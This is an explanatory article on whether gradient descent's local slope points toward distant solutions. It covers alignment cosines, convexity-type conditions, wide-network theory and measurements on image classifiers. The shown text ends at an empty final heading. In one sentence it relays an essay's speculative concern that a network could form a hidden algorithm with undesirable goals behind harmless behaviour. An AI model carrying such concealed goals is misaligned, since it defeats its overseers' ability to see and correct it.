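# Whether gradient descent can sense the direction of a distant optimum, and what that implies for training

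## What would it mean for gradient descent to sense a distant optimum?

Gradient descent is a method for finding a low point of a function by taking repeated small steps downhill. Augustin-Louis Cauchy proposed it in 1847, and variants of it now train most neural networks. A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) compared the weights to knobs. Each setting of the knobs gives a different rule for turning an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, into an output, such as a score for "dog".

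Training usually starts from random weights. A loss function measures how far the network's outputs are from the correct ones on the training examples, and training aims to make this loss small. The gradient of the loss contains one number for each weight, the rate at which the loss would change if only that weight increased slightly. Gradient descent moves the weights a small step in the direction opposite the gradient, then computes the gradient again at the new weights. Each step changes the weights from *w* to *w* − *η*∇*L*(*w*), where *L* is the loss, ∇*L* is its gradient and *η* is the step size, or learning rate.

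For example, a network might have a single weight *w* that multiplies its input, and a single training example in which the input 2 should give 6. The loss is the squared error, *L*(*w*) = (2*w* − 6)². At *w* = 1 the loss is 16 and its slope is −16, so raising *w* slightly lowers the loss. A gradient descent step with a step size of 0.05 moves *w* to 1.8, where the loss is 5.76.

Real training sets may hold millions of examples, and computing the gradient over all of them for every step would be wasteful. Practitioners instead use stochastic gradient descent (SGD), in which they compute the average gradient on a small batch of examples (a mini-batch), take a step, and repeat with another batch. Each batch gives only a noisy estimate of the full gradient. After training, they measure the network's performance on a separate test set, because they want the network to generalise, meaning to give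 sensible answers to inputs that were not in the training set.

### A local quantity and a faraway goal

The gradient at a given setting of the weights depends only on the loss in the immediate neighbourhood of that setting. If the loss changed everywhere else, even enough to move the lowest point to the opposite side of the landscape, the gradient would stay the same. It can therefore carry information about distant points only if some regularity in the landscape relates the loss nearby to the loss far away. Yet training routinely reaches good solutions a long way from its random start. *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah, 2017) counts the reliance on local properties to pursue a global objective among the main deficiencies of deep learning. *Topological Exploration of High-Dimensional Empirical Risk Landscapes* (2026) starts from the puzzle that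 simple local procedures keep succeeding on landscapes that may have many separate low points.

Gradient descent is usually pictured as a walker who can't see ahead. The mathematics magazine Plus describes a hiker in mist so thick that only the ground underfoot shows which way is down. The hiker could easily get stuck in a high hollow, which corresponds to a poor local minimum, and in the late 1990s many researchers expected the same to happen to neural networks. LeCun and colleagues report that large networks rarely get stuck this way in practice, and nearly always reach solutions of similar quality wherever they start. On this picture, gradient descent succeeds because the loss landscape has good minima everywhere or few traps on the way to them.

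On the rival view, the gradient already points partly toward the distant optimum. *Visible loss landscape basins don't correspond to distinct algorithms*, an essay on the LessWrong forum, bases this view on work on grokking, in which a network fits its training data and only much later generalises. According to the essay, the first gradients point mostly toward memorising the examples, but they also contain "a bit of an arrow pointing towards the general algorithm". The network would then be moving toward the general solution from the start and would not need to find it by chance later.

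Successful training doesn't show whether gradient descent can sense a distant optimum, because if good solutions lie in every direction, it will reach one even without information about where they are. The question matters in practice because if the gradient does point partly toward a good solution, training can make steady progress while test results stay flat, and stopping the run then would lose that progress. The essay also raises a speculative AI safety concern that an algorithm with undesirable goals might form in the weights while a harmless one still accounts for nearly everything the network does.

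### Two meanings of "sensing"

Gradient descent senses nothing in the literal sense, and the figure of speech covers two properties that are easy to confuse. One is geometric. Choose a solution *w*\* and ask whether the negative gradient has a positive inner product with the direction from the current weights to *w*\*. (To take the inner product of two lists of numbers, multiply them entry by entry and add up the results. It is positive when the angle between the two directions is less than 90 degrees.) The significance of the sign comes out of a line of algebra in Guille-Escuret, Naganuma and colleagues (2023), in *No Wrong Turns*. After one step,

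new distance² = old distance² − 2*η* × (inner product) + *η*² × (length of gradient)².

If *η* is small enough, the last term is negligible, so the step moves the weights closer to *w*\* when the inner product is positive and further away when it is negative.

Reducing the loss does not guarantee that the weights move closer to the optimum. LeCun and colleagues describe the negative gradient as taking the weights "closer to a minimum", which is a safe description of the change in loss but not always true of distance. A river always runs downhill, yet it can flow away from its mouth for long stretches. Certain conditions on the loss landscape, such as one-point convexity, rule out these detours.

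The other property is informational, and it concerns a whole family of possible tasks. Suppose that the correct outputs come from an unknown rule *h*, the target function, which belongs to a large collection of candidates. Hold the weights fixed and compute the gradient that each candidate would produce. If the gradient comes out almost the same whichever candidate is the true one, following it can hardly lead to the right one. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues turned this into a number:

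Var = average over *h* of ‖∇*F*ₕ(*w*) − average gradient‖²,

where *F*ₕ is the loss when *h* supplies the correct outputs and the average gradient is taken over all candidates. Takhanov (2025), in *The informativeness of the gradient revisited*, describes the same quantity as the sensitivity of the gradient to the choice of target function. It has nothing to do with the noise in SGD, which comes from the luck of the batch while the target stays fixed.

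A network with a single weight, starting at 0, shows that either property can hold without the other. In the first case, the solution is at 3 under one candidate target and at 5 under another, and the loss at 0 slopes down to the right at the same rate under both. The inner product is positive for both targets, so the geometric property holds, but the variance is zero and the gradient can't be used to tell which target is the true one. In the second case, the two possible solutions are at 5 and −5, and a ridge lies between the start and the true solution, so downhill at 0 always leads away from it. The inner product is negative, yet the gradient identifies the target perfectly. Anyone who knew the setup could work out the target from the gradient's sign, but gradient descent would move the weight in the wrong direction.

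Evidence about one property therefore does not settle the other. Measurements on an actual training run, which has one dataset and one target, are evidence about the geometric property, while the proofs that gradients are uninformative concern the informational property because they compare many targets at once.

### The alignment cosine

The inner product has an awkward feature as a measurement: it grows with the length of the gradient and with the distance to the target, neither of which has to do with direction. Dividing by both leaves the cosine of the angle between the negative gradient and the direction to the target:

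alignment cosine = (−∇*L*(*w*)) · (*w*\* − *w*) / (‖∇*L*(*w*)‖ × ‖*w*\* − *w*‖).

A value of 1 means the negative gradient points straight at the target, 0 means it is perpendicular to that direction, and −1 means it points directly away.

Suppose a model has three weights and its loss is *L* = ½(*x*² + 3*y*² + 9*z*²), a bowl with its lowest point at (0, 0, 0). At the weights (2, 2, 1) the gradient is (2, 6, 9), so the negative gradient is (−2, −6, −9), with length 11. The direction to the minimum is (−2, −2, −1), with length 3. Their inner product is 4 + 12 + 9 = 25 and the cosine is 25/33, about 0.76, an angle of roughly 41 degrees. The negative gradient points partly toward the minimum, but its largest component is along *z*, where the bowl is steepest and the weight has the least far to go. A step with *η* = 0.1 leads to (1.8, 1.4, 0.1) and cuts the distance from 3 to about 2.28.

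The cosine depends on which target is chosen. If the target were (5, 1, 1), the direction to it would be (3, −1, 0), and the cosine between that direction and the same gradient would be zero.

### Why a cosine of 0.01 can be large

In three dimensions, an arrow pointing in a random direction would have a cosine of at least 0.76 about one time in eight. Chance alignments are typically far smaller in the high-dimensional spaces of neural network weights. *Mathematics of Data Science* (Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer, 2026) gives a short derivation. Given two random directions in *d* dimensions, we can rotate the axes so that one of them lies along the first axis. The cosine between them is then the first coordinate of the other, a random arrow of length 1. The squares of its *d* coordinates add up to 1, and no coordinate is special, so each square averages 1/*d*. The typical size of the cosine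 is therefore 1/√*d*, which is 0.001 for a million weights. Two random directions in a high-dimensional space are therefore almost always nearly perpendicular.

With a million weights, a cosine of 0.01 is ten times the typical chance value, even though the angle is 89.4 degrees, which would look like a right angle in a drawing. Bandeira and colleagues also show that in high dimension, the probability that the cosine exceeds √(*ρ*/*d*) in size by chance is at most *e*^(−*ρ*/3). For a cosine of 0.01 with a million weights, *ρ* is 100 and the bound is about 3 in 10¹⁵.

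Suppose each of the million weights must move by the same amount to reach the optimum, some up and some down, and the gradient pushes equally hard on all of them. A cosine of 0.01 then means that it pushes 505,000 weights the right way and 495,000 the wrong way. That is 5,000 away from an even split, whereas a million coin tosses would typically land within about 500 of one. So the gradient can push nearly half the weights the wrong way and still contain a signal that chance would almost never produce.

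All this assumes a target fixed independently of the gradient. The endpoint of a training run does not qualify, because the run got there by adding up its own steps, and those steps are bound to align somewhat with their total. Measurements on real networks therefore need a stricter baseline.

### Which optimum?

So far *w*\* has been a single known point, but a neural network can have many equivalent solutions. Its hidden neurons are intermediate units that each compute something from the input and pass it on. If two neurons in the same hidden layer are swapped, along with all their incoming and outgoing weights, the network computes the same function, but its weights are a different point in space. A layer of 100 neurons can be rearranged in 100! ways, about 10¹⁵⁸, so any solution with 100 distinct neurons has that many equivalent copies. A gradient that points partly toward one copy may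 be perpendicular to the direction of another. If two neurons start with identical weights, their gradients are also identical, so gradient descent keeps them equal. The network then stays equally far from two solutions that differ only by a swap of those neurons, and can't reach either. Random starting weights prevent this by making the neurons different from the start.

Equally accurate solutions can also lie in quite different directions from the same starting weights, in ways that no swapping explains. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) compared two ways of further training language models of 3 to 4 billion weights: evolution strategies, which try random changes to the weights and favour those that score well, and GRPO, a gradient-based form of reinforcement learning. Starting from the same weights, the two methods reached matching accuracy but moved in almost perpendicular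 directions. On an arithmetic puzzle called Countdown, the cosine between the two displacements was about 0.0001, a few times the chance value for models of that size. Much of this movement may be drift that doesn't affect the answers, since by the paper's estimate only about a hundred directions matter to the task.

Good solutions also aren't necessarily isolated points. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) describes them as lying in wide, connected valleys. Curved paths of near-zero loss link solutions from separate runs, even where the straight line between them crosses a barrier of high loss. In such a valley, the natural target might be the nearest point on the floor, which changes as the weights move.

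Training may not reach an exact minimum, and one may not exist. With common classification losses, a network that gets every training example right can often keep lowering its loss indefinitely by scaling up its weights. Other networks never fit all their data. Guille-Escuret and colleagues describe these as moving about in a low-loss basin where the full gradient is small but the gradients from individual batches remain large. Finding the global minimum of a deep network is computationally infeasible, so they used the weights at the end of training as the target for their measurements.

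The lowest training loss may also be the wrong target. Lecture slides from the University of British Columbia, summarising a 2015 analysis by Choromanska and colleagues, describe finding a global minimum on the training set as "not useful". For example, a network learning clock arithmetic, the example behind the LessWrong essay, can drive its training loss close to zero either by storing the answer to every sum in the training set or by implementing a procedure that works for all sums. The stored answers are useless for a sum that was left out of training. A single gradient can have a positive inner product with the directions to both solutions, because in a space with so many dimensions, moving toward one need not mean moving away from the other.

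## How can a local slope carry information about a distant solution?

Optimisation theory has a family of rules under which the slope at one point constrains the loss elsewhere. Most of them put a lower limit on the inner product between the negative gradient and the direction to a solution *w*\*:

*P*(*w*) = (−∇*L*(*w*)) · (*w*\* − *w*).

Dividing *P* by the distance to *w*\* gives the rate at which the loss initially falls as the weights move straight toward *w*\*. A rule about *P* is therefore a rule about how steeply the loss falls in that direction.

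### Conditions with one fixed target

Convexity is the most demanding condition. A convex loss never dips below any of its tangent planes, so for any two weight settings *w* and *v*,

*L*(*v*) ≥ *L*(*w*) + ∇*L*(*w*) · (*v* − *w*).

Setting *v* = *w*\* and rearranging gives *P*(*w*) ≥ *L*(*w*) − *L*(*w*\*), where the right-hand side is the excess loss. The loss must therefore fall toward the solution steeply enough that, if the slope stayed constant, moving to *w*\* would remove at least the whole excess. In the three-weight bowl used earlier, the inner product at (2, 2, 1) is 25, twice the excess loss of 12.5. If a convex loss has several minimisers, the inequality holds for each of them.

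Neural networks don't have convex losses. Liu, Drusvyatskiy and colleagues (2023) point out in *Aiming towards the minimizers* that when a model has many more weights than training examples, its loss is almost never convex, even in a small neighbourhood of a solution. This is because the solutions tend to lie along curves, whereas in a convex loss every point on the straight line between two minimisers is also a minimiser. For example, a tiny network that multiplies its input by *u* and then by *v*, and should turn 1 into 1, has the loss (*uv* − 1)². The settings (1, 1) and (2, ½) are both perfect, but their midpoint (1.5, 0.75) gives an output of 1.125. The same kind of rescaling is possible in larger networks of ReLU units, which pass positive numbers on and replace negative ones with zero. Doubling the weights into a unit and halving the weights out of it doesn't change the network's output.

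Star-convexity keeps the inequality *P*(*w*) ≥ *L*(*w*) − *L*(*w*\*) but asks for it toward only one fixed minimiser. A bowl with pleated walls can satisfy it. A walk around such a bowl goes up and down over the pleats, while every straight walk to the centre descends. Quasar-convexity settles for a fraction *ζ* of the slope:

*P*(*w*) ≥ *ζ* (*L*(*w*) − *L*(*w*\*)), with 0 < *ζ* ≤ 1.

*Broximal Alignment for Global Non-Convex Optimization* (Gruntkowska, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives learning linear dynamical systems as a practical case. In these systems the next state is a fixed linear function of the current one, and learning them is closely related to training recurrent neural networks.

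One-point convexity drops the loss from the inequality and requires only that *P*(*w*) > 0 throughout a region. The direction to *w*\* is the same at every point on a straight line leading to it, so the condition means that the loss decreases all the way along every such line. Convexity implies star-convexity, which implies quasar-convexity, which implies one-point convexity wherever the loss is above its minimum. None of the converses holds. *An Alternative View* (Kleinberg, Li and Yuan, 2018) uses a quantified version, *P*(*w*) ≥ *c*‖*w*\* − *w*‖², and requires it only of a smoothed loss, averaged over the noise in SGD, so the condition can hold even when the original loss has narrow local minima.

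### A floor under the cosine, and a target that moves

A positive inner product may still be vanishingly small. The restricted secant inequality rules this out by tying *P* to the squared distance, and its companion, the upper error bound, limits the length of the gradient:

*P*(*w*) ≥ *μ*‖*w* − *w*\*‖² and ‖∇*L*(*w*)‖ ≤ *M*‖*w* − *w*\*‖.

Here *w*\* is the nearest minimiser, and the definition assumes that the minimisers form a convex set, such as a single point. The alignment cosine is *P* divided by the product of the gradient's length and the distance, so the two bounds imply that it is at least *μ*/*M* everywhere. Convexity doesn't guarantee the first bound. For example, the loss *w*⁴ is convex, but it is so flat near zero that its inner product, 4*w*⁴, falls below any fixed positive multiple of *w*².

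The aiming condition, which Liu and colleagues introduced, suits curved solution sets better. It assumes that the lowest possible loss is zero and lets the target change with the weights: *w*\* is whichever solution is nearest to *w*, and

*P*(*w*) ≥ *θ* *L*(*w*) for some *θ* > 0.

For a quadratic bowl *θ* is exactly 2, as in the example with 25 and 12.5. If there is only one solution, the aiming condition is the same as quasar-convexity. With many solutions the two conditions can differ, as Liu and colleagues show with a curved valley, *L*(*x*, *y*) = ½(*y* − *ax*²)², whose floor is a parabola. Let *a* be 1 and start at (0, 0.5), where the loss is 0.125. The negative gradient is (0, −0.5) and points straight at the nearest solution, (0, 0), with an inner product of 0.25. The point (1, 1) is an equally good solution, but the inner product with the direction to it is −0.25, so a small step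 takes the weights further from it. The aiming condition holds close to the origin, but the loss is not quasar-convex on any neighbourhood of the origin, however small, toward any point of the parabola inside it.

Liu and colleagues prove that the aiming condition holds near the solution set for any sufficiently smooth loss that grows at least quadratically with distance from that set, meaning that *L*(*w*) ≥ (*α*/2) × distance². As the weights approach the set, *θ* can be taken ever closer to 2. The faster the curvature of the loss varies, the smaller the radius their proof covers. The condition is therefore a substantial claim about a landscape only over long distances.

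The restricted secant inequality and aiming each imply the other when combined with an additional bound on the loss. The upper error bound caps the loss at (*M*/2) × distance², so together with the restricted secant inequality it implies aiming with *θ* = 2*μ*/*M*. Conversely, aiming and quadratic growth together make *P* at least (*θα*/2) × distance², which is the restricted secant inequality with the nearest solution as its target.

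A better-known condition, the Polyak-Łojasiewicz inequality, constrains the gradient's length, not its direction. It requires ‖∇*L*(*w*)‖² ≥ 2*αL*(*w*), so the gradient can't be small while the loss is high. This is enough for gradient descent to drive the loss to zero at an exponential rate, whether or not the gradient points toward a particular solution. Fast training is therefore weak evidence that the gradient points toward a distant solution.

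### What one step does to the distance

Let *D* be the distance to a fixed target, *g* the length of the gradient and *c* the alignment cosine. In this notation, the earlier formula for one step of size *η* is

new *D*² = *D*² − 2*ηgDc* + *η*²*g*².

As a function of *η* this is a parabola, lowest at *η* = *cD*/*g*. Substituting that value, as Guille-Escuret and colleagues do, leaves

new *D* = *D* × √(1 − *c*²).

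The best step ends at the point on its line closest to the target, where the line from the weights to the target meets the step at a right angle. In the bowl above, the cosine at (2, 2, 1) is 25/33 and the best step size is about 0.207, which cuts the distance from 3 to 1.96. The step that gets closest to the target does not always reduce the loss most. Here, a smaller step of 0.1 leaves a greater distance, 2.28, but a lower loss, 4.6 compared with 5.5.

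Now suppose the cosine is only 0.01. One step of the best size removes 0.005% of the distance. If the cosine stays at 0.01 and every step has the best size, about 61% of the distance remains after 10,000 steps and about 2% after 78,000. Guille-Escuret and colleagues measured cosines of around 0.01 in an image classifier. Progress depends on the square of the cosine, so a cosine ten times smaller needs a hundred times as many steps. At 0.001, the typical chance value for a million weights, 96% of the distance would remain after 78,000 steps. The calculation doesn't depend on the number of weights. A weak alignment is enough if the gradient keeps leaning toward the same point throughout the run, which is a demanding condition.

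The calculation also makes gradient descent look better than it is, because it assumes the best step size, which nobody training a network can choose without knowing *D* and *c*. A step of half the best size still achieves three quarters of the reduction in squared distance. A step of twice the best size achieves none, and Kleinberg and colleagues prove that anything larger increases the distance even though the gradient points the right way. Where the restricted secant inequality and the error bound hold, a fixed step size of *μ*/*M*² avoids this problem. Each step then multiplies the squared distance by at most 1 − *μ*²/*M*², the same factor that the best steps would give with a constant cosine of *μ*/*M*. No method that uses only gradients can guarantee a faster rate on every loss that meets the two bounds.

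Under the aiming condition the target can change from step to step, but this does no damage. After a step toward the nearest solution, some other solution may be nearer still, and then the distance to the solution set has fallen by more than the formula allows. Liu and colleagues combine aiming with quadratic growth and with a limit *β* on how fast the gradient of each example's loss can change. One SGD step then multiplies the expected squared distance by at most

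1 − *αη*(*θ* − *βη*).

The best step size, *η* = *θ*/(2*β*), makes this 1 − *θ*²/(4*κ*), where *κ* = *β*/*α* is a condition number. This guarantees the same progress as a constant cosine of *θ*/(2√*κ*), which is 0.005 when *θ* = 1 and *κ* = 10,000.

### Why very wide networks satisfy these conditions

Suppose a network's outputs were a linear function of its weights, and let *F*(*w*) be the list of its errors on the training examples. The loss is *L*(*w*) = ½‖*F*(*w*)‖², and each error changes linearly to zero as the weights move in a straight line from *w* to any solution. Therefore *P*(*w*) = ‖*F*(*w*)‖² = 2*L*(*w*), which is the aiming condition with *θ* = 2, and it holds toward every solution, not just the nearest.

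Real networks are not linear in their weights, but very wide ones are nearly linear close to their initial weights. For example, a network might have one hidden layer of 10,000 neurons, with weights of size about 1 and an output divided by √10,000 = 100. To change the output by 1, each neuron's weight needs to move by only about 0.01, because 10,000 contributions of 0.01/100 add up to 1. The second-order effects, which make the network nonlinear, are about 0.01²/100 per neuron and add up to about 0.01. The weight vector, whose length is about 100, moves a distance of about 1. A wider layer makes the nonlinear part smaller still and leaves this distance about the same. So a solution lies close to the initial weights, in a region where the loss landscape is almost the same as a linear model's.

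Liu and colleagues turn this into a theorem about fully connected networks of any fixed depth. They assume squared loss, bounded inputs, a linear output layer, twice-differentiable activation functions (which excludes ReLU) and weights drawn independently from a standard normal distribution. The training examples must also be distinguishable to the network. They measure this with the neural tangent kernel, a table with one row and one column per training example. Each entry is the inner product of the gradients of the network's outputs on two examples. If the kernel's smallest eigenvalue *λ* is positive, small changes in the weights can adjust the outputs on all the examples independently.

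The theorem covers a ball of radius *r* around the starting weights, where *r* must be at least of order 1/√*λ*. For *n* training examples and depth *l*, the width must be at least of order

*n* × *r*^(6*l*+2) / *λ*²,

ignoring logarithmic factors. With high probability over the random start, the ball then contains a solution with zero loss, and the aiming condition holds throughout the ball with *θ* = 1. If *r* is made somewhat larger, SGD with a constant step size is likely to remain inside the ball and to approach the solution set at an exponential rate. In this setting the gradient really does carry information about where a solution lies, from the first step to the last.

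The theorem requires a very wide network. At *l* = 3, the required width grows with the 20th power of the radius, so doubling the radius multiplies the width by about a million. The required width also grows in proportion to the number of examples. Liu and colleagues' own demonstration used 1,000 neurons in each of three hidden layers on MNIST, which has 60,000 handwritten digits for training. Minibatch SGD and full gradient descent, both with a step size of 0.1, reduced the loss at almost the same rate per step. The theory predicts this behaviour, though the network was far narrower than the theorem requires. The result is encouraging, but a loss curve doesn't measure the direction of the gradients.

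### How far ordinary training departs from the wide regime

Guille-Escuret and colleagues cite earlier work that found that the near-infinite-width regime differs from practical training. One difference is that practical training often continues long after the network classifies every example correctly, and the weights move far from where they started. Ji and Telgarsky (2020), in *Directional convergence and alignment in deep learning*, trained a network with 10,000 hidden neurons on simple two-dimensional data. The boundary between the two classes kept changing after the network had classified every example correctly, and it ended up far from the boundary of the corresponding near-linear model, so even this width did not keep training in the linear regime.

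The size of the starting weights matters as well as the width. *Early Neuron Alignment in Two-layer ReLU Networks with Small Initialization* (Min, Mallada and Vidal, 2024) analyses networks that start with very small weights. A neuron's incoming weights hardly change direction in the near-linear regime, but in these networks they change direction in the first stage of training. The analysis assumes two classes of data, where inputs with the same label have positive inner products and inputs with different labels have negative ones. The sign of a neuron's outgoing weight assigns it to one class. If the neuron responds to at least one example of that class at the start, it turns until it responds to all of them and to none of the other class.

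This happens while the weights are still tiny and the loss has barely moved. It takes time at most of order (log *n*)/√*m*, where *m* measures how well the data are separated. This bound doesn't depend on how small the starting weights are, but the loss takes longer to fall when they are smaller. Once a neuron has turned toward its class, it keeps to that class for the rest of training. The early gradients therefore determine a lasting feature of the final network, even though they don't point at a nearby solution, since the weights grow without limit as training continues.

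### When the optimum is at infinity

It is normal for a classifier's weights to grow without limit during training. With two classes and cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, each example contributes ln(1 + *e*^(−*s*)), where *s* is the network's score for the correct answer. This is positive for every finite score, so scaling up the weights can keep lowering the loss. In a three-layer network without biases (constants added to the units' inputs), doubling all the weights multiplies the scores by 8. A score of 3 becomes 24, and the loss on that example drops from 0.05 to about 4 × 10⁻¹¹. No finite weights minimise the loss, so there is no *w*\* to measure a distance to.

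A point at infinity can still have a direction. Ji and Telgarsky prove that the direction of the weights, *w*/‖*w*‖, converges as training continues. Under a further smoothness assumption, the angle between the negative gradient and the weight vector goes to zero. The negative gradient's alignment cosine with the limiting direction therefore tends to 1, its maximum.

This applies only late in training, because the starting loss must be so low that the network already classifies every example correctly. The theory also assumes infinitesimally small steps and two classes. Multiplying the weights by a constant must multiply the outputs by a fixed power of that constant, which excludes biases and the skip connections of many modern architectures. The alignment result also requires a smoothness assumption that excludes ordinary ReLU units but allows squared ones. In experiments on the CIFAR image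 dataset, Ji and Telgarsky saw the networks' normalised scores stabilise even in a DenseNet, an architecture outside their theory, trained with SGD. This supports convergence in direction beyond the theorem's assumptions but doesn't test the alignment of the gradient.

A cosine near 1 between the gradient and the weight vector provides very little new information about direction. A gradient parallel to the weight vector only makes the vector longer, and by that stage its direction is already almost fixed. Alignment also doesn't guarantee that the direction converges. Ji and Telgarsky mention a smooth loss, shaped like a Mexican hat, on which the weights spiral outward forever. The gradient can line up with the weight vector there too, but individually negligible deviations add up, so the vector never stops turning.

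### Halfway between two solutions

Suppose a landscape has two solutions, *a* and *b*, and the weights are exactly halfway between them. The directions to *a* and *b* are then opposite, so their inner products with the negative gradient are equal in size and opposite in sign. The negative gradient therefore can't point toward both, which means one-point convexity can't hold everywhere toward each of several optima.

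One-point convexity can't hold everywhere even toward *a* alone. The gradient at *b* is zero, so its inner product with the direction to *a* is also zero, but the condition requires it to be positive. Any network with interchangeable neurons has many equivalent solutions, so for such a network one-point convexity can hold only in a limited region, such as around one solution or one training path.

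The midpoint is especially uninformative when *b* is a copy of *a* with two neurons swapped. The two neurons are identical there, so gradient descent can't separate them, and the gradient's inner product with the direction to either copy is exactly zero. Near this midpoint, a small difference between the neurons determines which copy is closer, but the local slope gives almost no information about which one it is.

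The aiming condition avoids part of the problem by using the nearest solution as its target, but Gruntkowska and colleagues prove that it can hold everywhere only if the solution set is connected. Their proof refines the midpoint argument. Suppose the solution set had two separate pieces, and draw a line segment between the closest pair of points, one from each piece. The loss is zero at both ends, so its slope along the segment is zero somewhere in between. The nearest solution to that point is one of the ends, so the direction to it lies along the segment and *P* is zero. Aiming then forces the loss there to be zero too, which makes the point a solution closer to either end than the ends are to each other. This contradicts the choice of the closest pair.

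The two-weight network with loss (*uv* − 1)² shows the failure. Its solutions form two separate curves, one with both weights positive and one with both negative. The curves are closest at (1, 1) and (−1, −1). At the midpoint between these points, (0, 0), the gradient is zero and the loss is 1. Gradient descent would never move from there, but if it started slightly closer to one curve, it would head for that curve.

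Gruntkowska and colleagues allow for disconnected solutions and bad local minima by replacing gradient steps with jumps to the lowest point within a fixed distance *t* of the current weights. They call a landscape broximally aligned if it meets two requirements. First, whenever the weights are more than *t* away from every solution, a jump must not overshoot one chosen solution. This means that at the landing point, the direction back to the start of the jump and the direction to that solution must be at least 90 degrees apart. Second, any point that is strictly the lowest within distance *t* must be a global minimum. On such a landscape, the method never moves away from the chosen solution and reaches an exact global minimum in a number of jumps of order *D*²/*t*². One example is |*x*| + 10 sin *x*, which has infinitely many local minima. Gradient descent with small steps would get stuck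 in the dip where it started, but jumps of up to 2*π* can always reach the next dip.

The new condition covers all quasar-convex losses, whatever the value of *t*. Gruntkowska and colleagues say it also generalises aiming, but their proof of that requires a unique minimiser, so it doesn't cover the curved valleys that aiming was designed for. The jumps are also generally intractable to compute. If *t* is at least the distance to a solution, one jump is enough, but finding where to land is as hard as the original problem. Each step requires finding the lowest point within a whole ball, and a gradient doesn't contain that information.

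## Do gradients in real training runs point toward where training ends?

Researchers can't check the conditions above directly on a large network, so they use its final weights in place of the optimum and test whether the gradients during training pointed toward them. Studies of image classifiers have usually found that the gradients did. It is harder to say how much this reveals about the loss landscape, because the gradients also determine where training ends.

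### Signs, distances and cosines

Kleinberg and colleagues trained two image classifiers with skip connections, which carry signals past some of the layers: a ResNet with 34 layers and about 1.2 million weights, and a DenseNet with 100 layers and about 0.8 million. They trained each network on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, collections of small colour photographs in 10 and 100 classes. Each combination of network and dataset ran five times from different starting weights for 300 epochs, or passes through the training data. At the start of every epoch, they computed the inner product between the negative gradient and the direction to the weights at epoch 300, and they reported the lowest of the five values. It was positive at every epoch from the fifth on, except during the starting period of DenseNet on CIFAR-10.

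Kleinberg and colleagues also checked whether the result depended on the exact path. At each epoch, they picked 100 random points within a distance of 0.5 from the current weights, which is about the length of SGD's longest step. The gradients at these points also had positive inner products with the direction to where training ended. A VGG network with about a million weights, an older design without skip connections, did not show the pattern. They suggested that this difference might be why ResNets and DenseNets are slightly easier to optimise.

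In *SGD Converges to Global Minimum in Deep Learning via Star-Convex Path*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2019) measured the distance between the current weights and the final weights during training. They trained a plain fully connected network and variants of AlexNet and Inception, two older image classifiers, on CIFAR-10. They used constant step sizes, batches of 128 images, no weight decay and no momentum (adding a fraction of the previous step to each new one). The training loss fluctuated, but the distance fell epoch after epoch in all three networks.

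They then tested star-convexity, which requires the inner product to be at least as large as the excess loss. Summed over each epoch, the inequality held throughout training on MNIST, but only after the first several epochs on CIFAR-10. The inequality failed at many more individual steps when the network was too small to fit its training data.

Guille-Escuret and colleagues measured the alignment cosine directly. They ran each training twice, with the same starting weights and the same batches in the same order, so that the second run retraced the first. At every step of the second run, they computed the cosine between the negative batch gradient and the direction from the current weights to the first run's final weights. For an 18-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, the cosine stayed mostly between 0.0075 and 0.02.

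The 2023 preprint by Guille-Escuret and colleagues reports no negative cosines on CIFAR-10, but the version published in 2024 reports that one or two can be slightly negative near the end, depending on the random seed. For a 50-layer ResNet on ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes, the preprint reports a cosine above 0.0018 for most of training. The published version omits that figure and reports that the cosine was positive except at a few very early steps.

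Both versions of the paper report a cosine above 0.05 after the second epoch for a small transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, trained on WikiText-2, a set of two million tokens of Wikipedia text. The paper's charts don't support this, since their scale stops near 0.04.

### A random walk also points toward its own end

The main objection to all these results is that the run's own steps produced the target. With plain SGD and a constant step size, the path from the current weights to the final ones is the sum of the steps still to come. Let *r* be their number, and let *g*₁ be the current gradient and *g*ᵣ the last. Then

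final weights − current weights = −*η*(*g*₁ + *g*₂ + … + *g*ᵣ),

and the inner product of the current negative gradient with this direction is

*P* = *η*(‖*g*₁‖² + *g*₁ · *g*₂ + … + *g*₁ · *g*ᵣ).

The term *η*‖*g*₁‖² is positive on any landscape. It appears only because the current step is part of the displacement to the endpoint. The other terms depend on the landscape, and they are positive when later gradients tend to be positively aligned with the current one.

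To see how large a cosine the self-term can produce alone, suppose that every gradient has the same length *g* and a random direction. If the space has far more dimensions than the walk has steps, the steps are nearly perpendicular to one another. The other terms then almost vanish, leaving *P* ≈ *ηg*². By Pythagoras's theorem, the distance to the end is about *ηg*√*r*. Dividing *P* by this distance and by the length of the gradient gives

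alignment cosine ≈ 1/√*r*.

This is the random-walk baseline, which Guille-Escuret and colleagues derive in their own discussion of the problem.

A random walk also approaches its end point steadily, even though its steps are chosen without reference to that point. Suppose a walk takes 100 steps of length 1, each perpendicular to all the others. It starts at distance 10 from its end point, and each step reduces the squared distance by exactly 1. The distance is about 7.1 after 50 steps, 5 after 75, and 1 after 99. The cosine of the angle between a step and the direction to the end point is 0.1 at the first step, 0.2 when 25 steps remain, and 1 at the last.

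In high dimension, even a random walk is almost certain to give a positive cosine. The terms other than the self-term don't cancel perfectly, but for random directions in *d* dimensions their sum is typically about √(*r*/*d*) times the size of the self-term. An 18-layer ResNet has about 12 million weights, and the CIFAR-10 run took about 37,000 steps, so this ratio is about 0.06. A negative cosine would need a fluctuation about 18 times the typical size. Real gradient noise is not spread evenly over all the dimensions, so a negative cosine is less unlikely than this estimate implies, but a random walk would still produce roughly the same long row of positive cosines.

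The same reasoning weakens the other two results. A random walk's distance to its endpoint also falls steadily, so Zhou and colleagues' curves don't distinguish training from a random walk. Kleinberg and colleagues used the gradient over all the training data, which removes the noise of individual batches. But in a random walk of 300 independent steps, one per epoch, every step would still have a positive inner product with the direction to the walk's end. Kleinberg and colleagues reported inner products rather than cosines, so we can't compare the strength of the alignment with the baseline.

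Star-convexity is a better test because it compares the inner product with the loss, and nothing about a random walk makes that inequality hold. The self-term still inflates the inner product, especially when the steps are large. But small networks have the self-term too, so it doesn't obviously explain why they failed the test more often.

### Measured cosines against the baseline

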